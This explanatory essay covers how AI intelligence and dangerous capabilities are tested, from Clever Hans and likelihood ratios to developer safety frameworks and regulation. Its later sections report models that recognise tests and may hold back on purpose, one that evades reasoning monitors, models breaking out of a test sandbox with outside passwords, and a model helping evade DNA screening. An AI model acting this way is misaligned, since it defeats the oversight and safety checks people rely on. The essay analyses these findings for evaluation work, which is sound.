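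Human examiners also give away answers, even to animals. In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, tell the time and identify composers, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission found no trickery, and Hans could perform without his trainer. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had learnt to stop tapping when people's expressions changed, and Pfungst's own face gave away the answer even when he tried to prevent it.

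Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, retells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* to argue that people who test AI should run more control experiments like Pfungst's. A language model can't see the examiner's face, but it can pick up hints from the wording of a question. For example, "Are you sure about the second step?" strongly hints that the second step is wrong. A careful examiner would sometimes ask this about correct steps too.

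Examiners would also have to write new questions. Turing's dialogue has been in print since 1950, so a language model that explains why Christmas doesn't count as a winter's day may be repeating that dialogue.

Ng has proposed something close to an oral exam that lasts several days. In his "Turing-AGI Test", a judge designs a job for a candidate who works through a computer. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have them take calls and respond to feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. The judge doesn't reveal the job in advance, so developers can't tune a model to it as they can to published questions. The test also measures whether the machine can learn during the exam, which a short oral exam mostly doesn't.

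### How much a pass should count

The advantage of an unseen oral exam is easiest to see with likelihood ratios. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 95% of machines that think would pass a certain written exam, but that 60% of machines that don't think would pass it too, because they have trained on so many similar questions. Suppose also that 80% of thinking machines would pass an unseen oral exam, along with 10% of the others. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of

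written exam: 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6

oral exam: 0.80 / 0.10 = 8

The oral exam is much better evidence of thinking than the written one, although fewer machines pass it, because few unthinking machines do. Someone who began with even odds that a machine thinks should raise that probability to about 61% if it passes the written exam, or 89% if it passes the oral one. In a group divided equally between thinking and unthinking machines, 45 in 100 would pass the oral exam and about 78 in 100 the written one.

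For a failure, the ratios are 0.05 / 0.40 ≈ 0.13 for the written exam and 0.20 / 0.90 ≈ 0.22 for the oral one. Failing the written exam lowers the probability that the machine thinks to 11%, and failing the oral exam lowers it to 18%. With these numbers, the written exam is slightly better at showing that a machine doesn't think. It also costs much less, so it is a sensible first test.

If a machine passes ten written exams, it is tempting to multiply the ratio by itself ten times:

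(0.95 / 0.60)¹⁰ ≈ 99

That would raise the probability from 50% to 99%. But multiplying is correct only if, once we know whether a machine thinks, its result on one exam gives no further information about its result on the next. Similar exams don't meet this condition, because a machine that passes a law exam by having read thousands of exam questions will probably pass a medical exam for the same reason.

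Suppose that half of the unthinking machines have read so much that they pass every written exam, and that the other half pass each one 20% of the time. On any single exam, 60% of them still pass, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. But about 50% of them pass all ten, because the well-read half never fails. Even if every thinking machine that passed the first exam also passed the other nine, the ratio for ten passes would be

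0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9

and the probability would rise only to about 66%, compared with 61% after one exam. Adding the oral exam to a single written one would do far more. If reading a lot of exam questions gives an unthinking machine no advantage in the oral exam, the two ratios do multiply, to about 12.7, for a probability of 93%.

Nobody knows the real figures, which vary by machine and exam. But the example shows why the variety of tests matters more than the number a machine has passed.

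### Is intelligence just doing well on tests?

If being intelligent consists in passing tests, then passing them can't be weak evidence of intelligence. Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, came close to this view. They proposed to define the field of AI as "Psychometric AI", after psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities with tests. In their first version, something is intelligent if and only if it excels at all established, validated tests of intelligence. They found this too narrow, so they included tests of any mental ability, such as mechanical skill or creativity (for example, listing unusual uses for tin cans), and required only solid performance.

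The robot PERI could solve a puzzle with four coloured blocks in seconds, while a clever person might need half an hour. But its builders had given it a method for puzzles of that kind. A child who solved the puzzle so fast would probably be good at other things too, but we can infer very little about PERI's other abilities from its success. Psychologists had validated the tests on people, so that validation didn't justify broader conclusions about a robot.

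Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, recall that in 2003, the year the definition was proposed, a computer program did quite well on standard human IQ tests. This is a more awkward case for the definition, because hardly anyone would call that program as intelligent as an ordinary person. Bringsjord and Schimanski could reply that it had passed only some of the tests. That reply was stronger when each kind of test needed a new program. A language model may have read about nearly every established test, and could do fairly well on many of them without being good at anything else.

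François Chollet, an AI specialist at Google when Communications of the ACM interviewed him, thinks that tests of skill measure the wrong thing. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently for tasks that one's training didn't prepare one for. If two people are equally skilled at chess, but one needed ten years of practice and the other needed one, the faster learner has shown more intelligence. He said that GPT-4 probably passed the bar exam because it had seen enough similar examples, and that it had no real understanding of law.

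Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising other puzzles shouldn't help much. In the interview, from about 2024, Chollet said the best AI systems scored roughly 30% and people 80%. He also said language models relied entirely on memorisation and could not adapt.

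That last claim did not hold up for long. Soon after the 2024 ARC contest, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on 100 new puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. It evidently could adapt to rules it hadn't seen, but at that price it may not have done so efficiently, and Chollet's definition was about efficiency.

Mitchell's group then asked for reasons, as an oral examiner would. They had o3, two other reasoning models and some people solve puzzles from a simpler version of ARC, giving both the grid and the rule behind it. When their grids were right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. For the rest of their correct grids, the models gave a rule that didn't fit the examples, or one that fitted but missed the idea behind the puzzle.

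So a correct grid is weaker evidence of having grasped the idea when a model produces it than when a person does. But not all of the remaining 30% are false passes. A model may find the right rule and describe it badly, and someone who finds an unintended rule that fits every example has still worked something out.

### The claim that human-level AI has arrived

In February 2026 the journal Nature published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the San Diego Turing tests.) They informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. According to Erika Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, they required breadth across many fields and depth within them. They didn't require perfection,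 which no individual person achieves.

The four authors sorted the evidence into tiers instead of relying on a single test. The lowest, which they called Turing-test level, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. They put revolutionary scientific discoveries in a superhuman tier because very few people make any. In their view, the best language models had already reached the first two tiers.

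Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should do the same for machines. On this view, no single test settles the matter, but "evidence accumulates".

Several results are better evidence than one, but how much better depends on whether the same trick could produce them all. The essay's case is stronger than a list of exam results because its tiers have different weaknesses. Careless interrogators can help a machine pass a Turing test but not solve olympiad mathematics problems, and having read the exam papers does little to help it seem human. The tiers still share some gaps, because a machine can reach both without ever finding out what a confused client needs.

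The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous, rejected the comparison with other people. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, he wrote, but not if they know that many people have been making things that look like fruit. Likewise, knowing that a speaker is an ordinary human without a phone is evidence about how they produce their answers, and using it is not bias. In terms of likelihood ratios, Maudlin is saying that an unintelligent speaker is more likely to give good answers if a large team of engineers built it to do so. This seems right, and it means that a machine has to do more than a person to justify the same conclusion.

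Maudlin went further, though, when another commenter asked whether any performance could convince him. He said that output alone never could, because Block's lookup table would give the same output. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with good output doesn't need to be as big as the universe. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which the essay disputes.

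Critics often point out that a child learns from far fewer examples than a language model does. The essay replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a single year. This is true of chess skill, but Chollet could still say that the slower learner had shown less intelligence. The essay's view is more useful for judging whether a model can do a familiar job, and Chollet's is more useful for judging how it will cope with an unfamiliar one.

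Other critics would discard the lowest tier. Communications of the ACM reported that speakers at a Royal Society meeting in London in October 2025, held for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, agreed that it was time to retire the Turing test. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that people are incredibly easy to fool and that Turing had overestimated them. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, thought the paper's influence should have faded quickly. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, said that passing the test proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations.

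Hall's complaint is a good reason to use better interrogators, but a weaker reason to stop questioning machines. Dillon also said that language models make the test irrelevant because they only predict the next words in a sequence. That describes how a model produces its answers, but it can't by itself show that the answers involve no thinking, just as a description of neurons firing can't show this about a person.

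Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also spoke at the meeting, replied to the Nature essay in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether there are people in them, including photographs they haven't seen before, but nobody concludes that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. They also describe an experiment in which language models and people rated how reliable news sources were. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was stated in the material.

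This evidence is useful because a test that scored only the ratings would have missed the difference. Some of their other evidence is dated. They cite studies from 2023 to show that AI can do only a small fraction of the tasks in most jobs, and say that language models struggle with long tasks. By November 2026, the best agent was completing about two in five of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index.

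Mitchell questions what we can infer from a good score. She writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that in people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but in AI it doesn't. She gives the example of a word problem about a man who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190 regardless of the size of those five, but irrelevant details like this made all the models in one study perform substantially worse.

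A person who could solve olympiad problems but was thrown off by a mention of small kiwis would seem very odd. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think we should expect this unevenness from a system so unlike us. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that any single score combining them would be arbitrary. So neither a high IQ score nor one bizarre mistake shows whether a machine has broad abilities. People fall for optical illusions, which would look like ridiculous mistakes to a creature that didn't, but we don't take this as proof that people are unintelligent.

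*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply to the Nature essay, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. This makes the question in the essay's title less useful than it sounds. But people could use such answers to avoid ever conceding that a machine is intelligent. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that whenever machines master something we thought uniquely human, we downgrade it to a mechanical skill. We can avoid this by deciding before a test what a pass would show.

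### Proofs of open problems

AI proofs of open problems in mathematics are unusually good evidence of thinking, because a machine can't have memorised the answer to a question that nobody had answered. They also don't depend on a gullible judge, because mathematicians or a proof-checking program can verify each step regardless of who wrote it.

By early 2026, language models had produced correct proofs for several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues thought this changed little. They cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the results mainly reflected an ability to quickly search and recombine existing techniques. They added that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

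The point about obscurity was reasonable at the time. But by the end of 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which experts had worked on for decades. The point about recombination is harder to assess, since most human proofs also recombine existing techniques. Turing responded to a similar objection, that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work wasn't just the growth of a seed that teaching had planted, or the result of following well-known general principles.

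Turing also thought that mathematicians and philosophers tend to assume, mistakenly, that a mind that learns a fact sees all its consequences immediately. They therefore see no merit in merely working out the consequences. But a proof does just that, and finding one can take centuries.

A machine that doesn't reason is very unlikely to find a long proof by trying everything. If a proof takes 100 steps and ten moves are possible at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The machine needs some way to pick out promising moves, and doing that well is a large part of what people mean by mathematical ability. Luck is also a weak explanation, because almost no random sequence of steps is a proof, whereas a guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time.

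A new proof is therefore strong evidence that a system can work things out, at least in mathematics. The lack of one would have been almost no evidence against this, since the great majority of people can think but have never solved an open problem. How often a system fails matters for deciding whether to rely on it. If it solved one problem after failing at a thousand others of the same difficulty, the proof would still be correct, but nobody should count on the system to solve the next one.

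A proof is much weaker evidence of general intelligence. Mathematicians usually choose the problem and state it exactly, and a system can check its steps as it goes, which is rarely possible when advising a client. A person who had proved a famous theorem could almost certainly notice that a friend was upset, but we would need separate evidence that a machine could.

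## How do AI developers use tests to judge dangerous capabilities?

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. It can make that decision without settling whether the model thinks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a framework that names the abilities they consider most dangerous and the safeguards that should follow. They test models partly with questions much like exam questions, but a high mark on these questions is a reason for more caution.

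### What the thresholds describe

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four capability thresholds, two of them about chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialist that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

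OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets levels called High and Critical in three areas. OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but it still used those levels in November. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets "Critical Capability Levels" and, in some areas, lower levels that Google tracks.

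| Developer | Levels | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One threshold for each danger | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google | Critical, and in some areas Tracked | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment (AI systems pursuing unintended aims) |

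These lists don't cover everything the companies guard against. For example, Anthropic has no threshold for hacking but still blocks high-risk hacking requests in its public models.

The thresholds describe what people could do with a model, or what it could do by itself, and none of them is a test score. For weapons, the thresholds also need a baseline, because people can already get help from a search engine. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and the baseline for Anthropic's CB-2 is a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because, if developers compared each model only with its predecessor, many small increases could add up to a great danger without any single increase looking large.

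Nobody can responsibly test CB-1 directly by asking beginners to build a weapon. Anthropic therefore relies on indirect evidence. In 2025, when it was judging Claude Opus 4 against a similar threshold, it used questions about biological weapons, virology questions with images, longer written tasks, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and trials of how much the model helped people. Anthropic's *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports that these tests could not rule the danger out, so the company released the model with stronger safeguards. (A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model.)

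### Exam questions about dangerous subjects

Question sets are the easiest tests to run, and some have something like a pass mark. OpenAI wrote one on biological risks with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and a score of 80% is an indication that a model has reached the High level. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved biology organisations, scored 78.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored 63.3%.

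Yet GPT-Rosalind-6 is the same model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave it no extra training and changed only what it will answer and who may use it. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. The 15-point difference therefore reflects how often each model refused, rather than its knowledge.

Testers deal with refusals in several ways. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 48 right and refuses the other 20. Its score is then

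refusals count as wrong: 48 / 100 = 48%

refusals left out: 48 / 80 = 60%

refusals count as right: (48 + 20) / 100 = 68%

The last method is the most cautious, because it assumes the model knew every answer it declined to give. OpenAI uses it to estimate ability that safety training may be hiding. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% by this method, above the mark. It also scored above the marks on two of the other three tests for the High level, and OpenAI kept it at that level.

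The Virology Capabilities Test is a fixed set of difficult questions, some with images, drawn from research and practical laboratory work. The experts used as its human baseline scored 21.6%. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version of OpenAI's newest model with its biology filters turned off scored about 61%, excluding refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well, and GPT-6 Astra was roughly three points behind.

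Hard questions help developers judge danger because a beginner with a textbook can already find the answers to easy ones, so a model that knows those answers adds little. Questions about what goes wrong at the laboratory bench are closer to what a beginner lacks. A licensing exam with an expert average of 21.6% would be useless, though, since it would turn away nearly everyone fit to practise.

Still, a model that scores nearly three times as high as experts isn't three times as good at virology. An expert who doesn't know why an experiment failed can look at the samples, repeat a step or ask a colleague, and the test measures none of this. It also doesn't show whether a beginner could follow the model's advice. The high scores probably don't come from clues in the wording of the answers. SecureBio also uses a newer version of the test, designed to be harder to answer by shortcuts, and GPT-6.2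 Astra scored about 61% on that too.

### Experts working with the model

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, which comes closer to what the thresholds describe. The British experiment on judging illnesses was in effect an uplift study, in which people with chatbots did no better than a control group.

Anthropic ran an exercise with experts to test Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the exercise and quotes the system card. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. The scenarios seem to have been harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4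 for results produced with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

Sixteen hours is two working days, so if the graders had a team of the same size in mind, the work went about seven times as fast with the model. But that figure depends on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without the model, and experts may misjudge this when the work is unfamiliar. A second group doing the same task with ordinary tools would provide much better evidence.

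The exercise also revealed weaknesses that a question set would probably have missed. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and treated small variations on existing work as new ideas. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

### Who decides

Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but asks what result would have led to the opposite one. Anthropic hasn't set a number, and it concedes in its policy that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its in-house experts on the subject assess the risk, other staff comment, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision.

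This leaves a great deal to judgement, and Anthropic has been fairly open that some decisions were close. In June 2026 it called its conclusion that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the biology safeguards of the previous public model. That seems sensible when a decision is close, because the safeguards then don't depend on the company having classified the model correctly.

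The threshold for automated research is even harder to judge by tests. AI can cross it by doubling the rate of AI progress. The evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Given this estimate, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could not be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. However, METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, and Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

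A test result that crosses a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy required the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It argues, perhaps rightly, that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

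Outsiders have some say. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the published risk report omits important information. Its board and a separate trust must approve going ahead if the case for doing so depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous. In most cases, though, the company that will earn money from the release also judges the test results, whereas licensing boards do not let candidates grade their own exams.

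### What a low score can rule out

A low score on a well-run test is usually more informative than a high one. Someone who can help others develop a weapon almost certainly knows the answers to basic questions about it, so a model that doesn't know them probably isn't dangerous in that way. But knowing the answers doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because it may still lack everything else the work requires.

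Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of dangerous models would score above a certain mark, along with 60% of harmless ones. A developer thinks beforehand that there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. After the test, that chance is

high score: (0.20 × 0.98) / (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 29%

low score: (0.20 × 0.02) / (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 1%

The low score nearly rules out the dangerous ability, while the high score makes it only somewhat more likely. But a 29% chance of a catastrophic ability is enough to justify safeguards.

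To reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, a model must be able to carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by itself, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI ruled out this level for GPT-5.6. The stronger versions could find security flaws and develop pieces of an attack, but OpenAI reported that they couldn't carry out a whole attack on such a target by themselves.

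The next model, Astra, did better. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. That uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to restrict the model's network access, monitor its actions for signs of danger and pause internal work that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. Two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. Reaching the Critical level therefore led to safeguards and a short delay but did not prevent the model's release.

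Applying safeguards whenever danger can't be ruled out protects against missed threats but produces false alarms. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5 in 2025, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, according to a statement recorded by the document tracker ConductAtlas. False alarms mostly affect legitimate researchers, whose questions about viruses may look much like an attacker's.

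### When every model scores high

A test loses most of its value once every new model scores near the top, because no model gets the low score that could rule out danger and high scores no longer distinguish one model from another. This had happened with many of Anthropic's tests by the time of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company's conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low therefore involved judgement calls, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of its assessment.

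The Virology Capabilities Test can still measure improvement, since 61% is well short of a perfect score. But its expert baseline no longer distinguishes the leading models, because they all score far above it.

One response is to treat the lower threshold as crossed and focus on the next. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having CB-1 abilities. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* explains that its assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore focused on whether the model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. This is reasonable as long as the safeguards for the lower threshold work, so whether they work becomes the more important thing to test.

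Developers also write harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new ones from OpenAI. In one, a model reads about an experiment and estimates how likely the result is to support a given hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results that OpenAI obtained from seven academics, so the model can't have seen the answers in training. Another test simulates several weeks of laboratory work, in which the model has to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes.

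OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result on the laboratory test would be worrying, so it can use the test to see whether models are improving but not to classify them. A harder test helps with a decision only when someone has worked out what a given score would mean for people who use the model.

### From tests to safeguards in GPT-6.2 Astra

In discussing the decision about GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) first covers the tests for the High level, then those for the Critical level, then others that are only informative, and then safeguards.

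SecureBio received early versions of the model on 26 October, about three weeks before the release on 17 November. One had no biological safeguards, so the testers could see what the model could do without refusals. The model was good at rebuilding published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers alone, reaching between 78% and 107% of the benchmark results. On the question sets, the version with its filters off did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra in virology and on human pathogens, but worse in molecular biology and highly specialised biology. SecureBio concluded that the model was very capable but not a distinct step up.

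OpenAI also had two leading experts on pandemics try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They gave it short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. According to Turner, the experts found that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything new. One would get quite a different impression from its virology score, but the experts' finding counts against the Critical level more directly than any question set could.

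In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's decision that the model meets the High threshold in biology and chemistry. He notes that its scores on the High-level tests had fallen slightly. OpenAI was right not to treat this as a reason to relax, since a small fall from a high score can't rule much out. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves the Critical label in biology, though he isn't sure.

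The most important finding came from a test of the safeguards. OpenAI protects the model with separate filters that block dangerous requests and with training that teaches the model to refuse them. SecureBio asked an early version without the filters for help evading the safety checks that DNA suppliers make. The model refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier models had refused them all. In some cases it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and then gave advice that might have worked for a dangerous one too.

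After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters. The versions meant for the public, which had the filters, had refused them all from the start. The model's own refusals still matter because an attacker may find a way around the filters, and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers. A tester who measured only the model's knowledge would have had no reason to suspect the problem.

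Anthropic relies more on giving customers different versions of a model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has filters that block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor in early testing. Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before, so many of the earlier blocks were presumably false alarms.

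### Manipulation and passing for human

Of the three developers, only Google has a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to lead to severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says research on manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because the harm would develop more slowly than with other threats and society would have ways to defend itself.

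OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, but the second version dropped it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion fits these criteria less easily than weapons do, because people have always manipulated one another and a change in public opinion is hard to trace to a single cause. A threshold is therefore hard to set, though the danger is not necessarily small. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for persuasion either.

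European rules partly fill the gap. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to assess their most advanced models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company may therefore have to assess manipulation for the EU even if its own framework leaves it out. Anthropic deals with legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents.

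None of the three companies uses a pass in a Turing test as a threshold. This makes sense, because passing for human and changing someone's mind are different abilities. GPT-4.5 convinced most interrogators in San Diego that it was a person, but it didn't have to persuade them of anything else. A chatbot can be persuasive while admitting that it's a machine, just as customers may buy from someone they know is a salesman. Passing for human is more relevant to fraud, since a romance scam fails once the victim realises that the lover isn't real.

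A test of manipulation has to measure what people believe or do after talking to the model, and preferably compare them with a group that talked to somebody else or to nobody. Google's tests include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into ruining themselves, so they have to test persuasion on smaller matters and guess how far the results apply to larger ones.

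### Models that recognise a test

A low score can rule out danger only if the model performed as well as it could. Some models now seem to notice when they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card.

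Noticing a test isn't the same as cheating on it. Students usually try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. But a model might also do worse on purpose, perhaps because its training has taught it to avoid dangerous subjects, or because it expects a good result to bring restrictions. In the earlier example, 2% of dangerous models scored low. If 30% did so because they held back, then after a low score the chance of danger would be

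(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 16%

and the developer would have learnt very little, having started at 20%. High scores don't have this problem, because a model can pretend not to know an answer but can't pretend to know one. So the more often models hold back, the less a low score can reassure anyone.

Tests of behaviour are open to the same doubt. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 situations in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the situations, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The later models may be much better behaved, but they may also be better at recognising when they are being tested, and we can't tell from the percentages alone how much of the fall came from each.

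To allow for this, developers test versions without safeguards, and Google tries to give models the tools and computing power that a determined attacker would provide. Anthropic also monitors its models during training, reviews records of how they behave in internal use, brings in outside testers and studies what happens inside the models. Records of ordinary use are especially helpful because real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Google also tracks the underlying ability as a separate capability level. A model reaches that level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

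Some of these checks are getting weaker. OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In its policy, Anthropic also anticipates that AI systems will do much of the research behind risk assessments and could manipulate the results. The company would then have to check whether the evidence was sound before deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold.

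## How do regulators and professions decide what an AI system may do?

No regulator appears to have licensed an AI system because it passed a professional exam. GPT-4's bar exam result in 2023 didn't entitle it to represent clients, nor were the models that passed the US medical licensing exam allowed to practise as doctors. Regulators have mostly assessed each use of a product separately, and exam scores have played little part in their decisions. This approach seems right, because a licence lets its holder do far more than any exam tests.

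### Devices, prescriptions and legal advice

In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats disease generally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The manufacturer states an intended use, and the FDA judges the evidence for that use. If the agency clears a program to flag possible strokes on brain scans, the company can't sell it to find lung tumours. European device law also starts from the purpose the manufacturer declares. Some software doesn't need FDA review because it only advises doctors, who can check the reasons for its advice.

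A medical licence is much broader. It lets a doctor practise nearly any kind of medicine, and the state trusts the doctor to know when to send a patient to somebody else.

Federal law lets pharmacists dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a licensed practitioner, and the states decide who counts as one. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced that January, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner if the state authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The House sent the bill to committee. Perrone (2026) wrote in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report from July, that state and federal laws still limited prescribing to licensed professionals.

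US states also restrict the practice of law. Anyone may publish general legal information, but applying the law to a particular person's problem usually requires admission to the bar. This line is hard to draw for a chatbot, which might explain what an eviction notice is and then tell a tenant how to answer one in the same conversation.

Regulators can also act against companies for unsupported claims about their AI systems. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and in 2024 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. A bar exam score would be some evidence, but it wouldn't show that the service could handle a real client's case.

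Lawyers may use AI, but they remain responsible for the result. Judges have fined several lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Managers don't need a licence, so a company can put an AI system in charge of a production line whether or not the system could pass an MBA exam.

### Utah's prescription pilot

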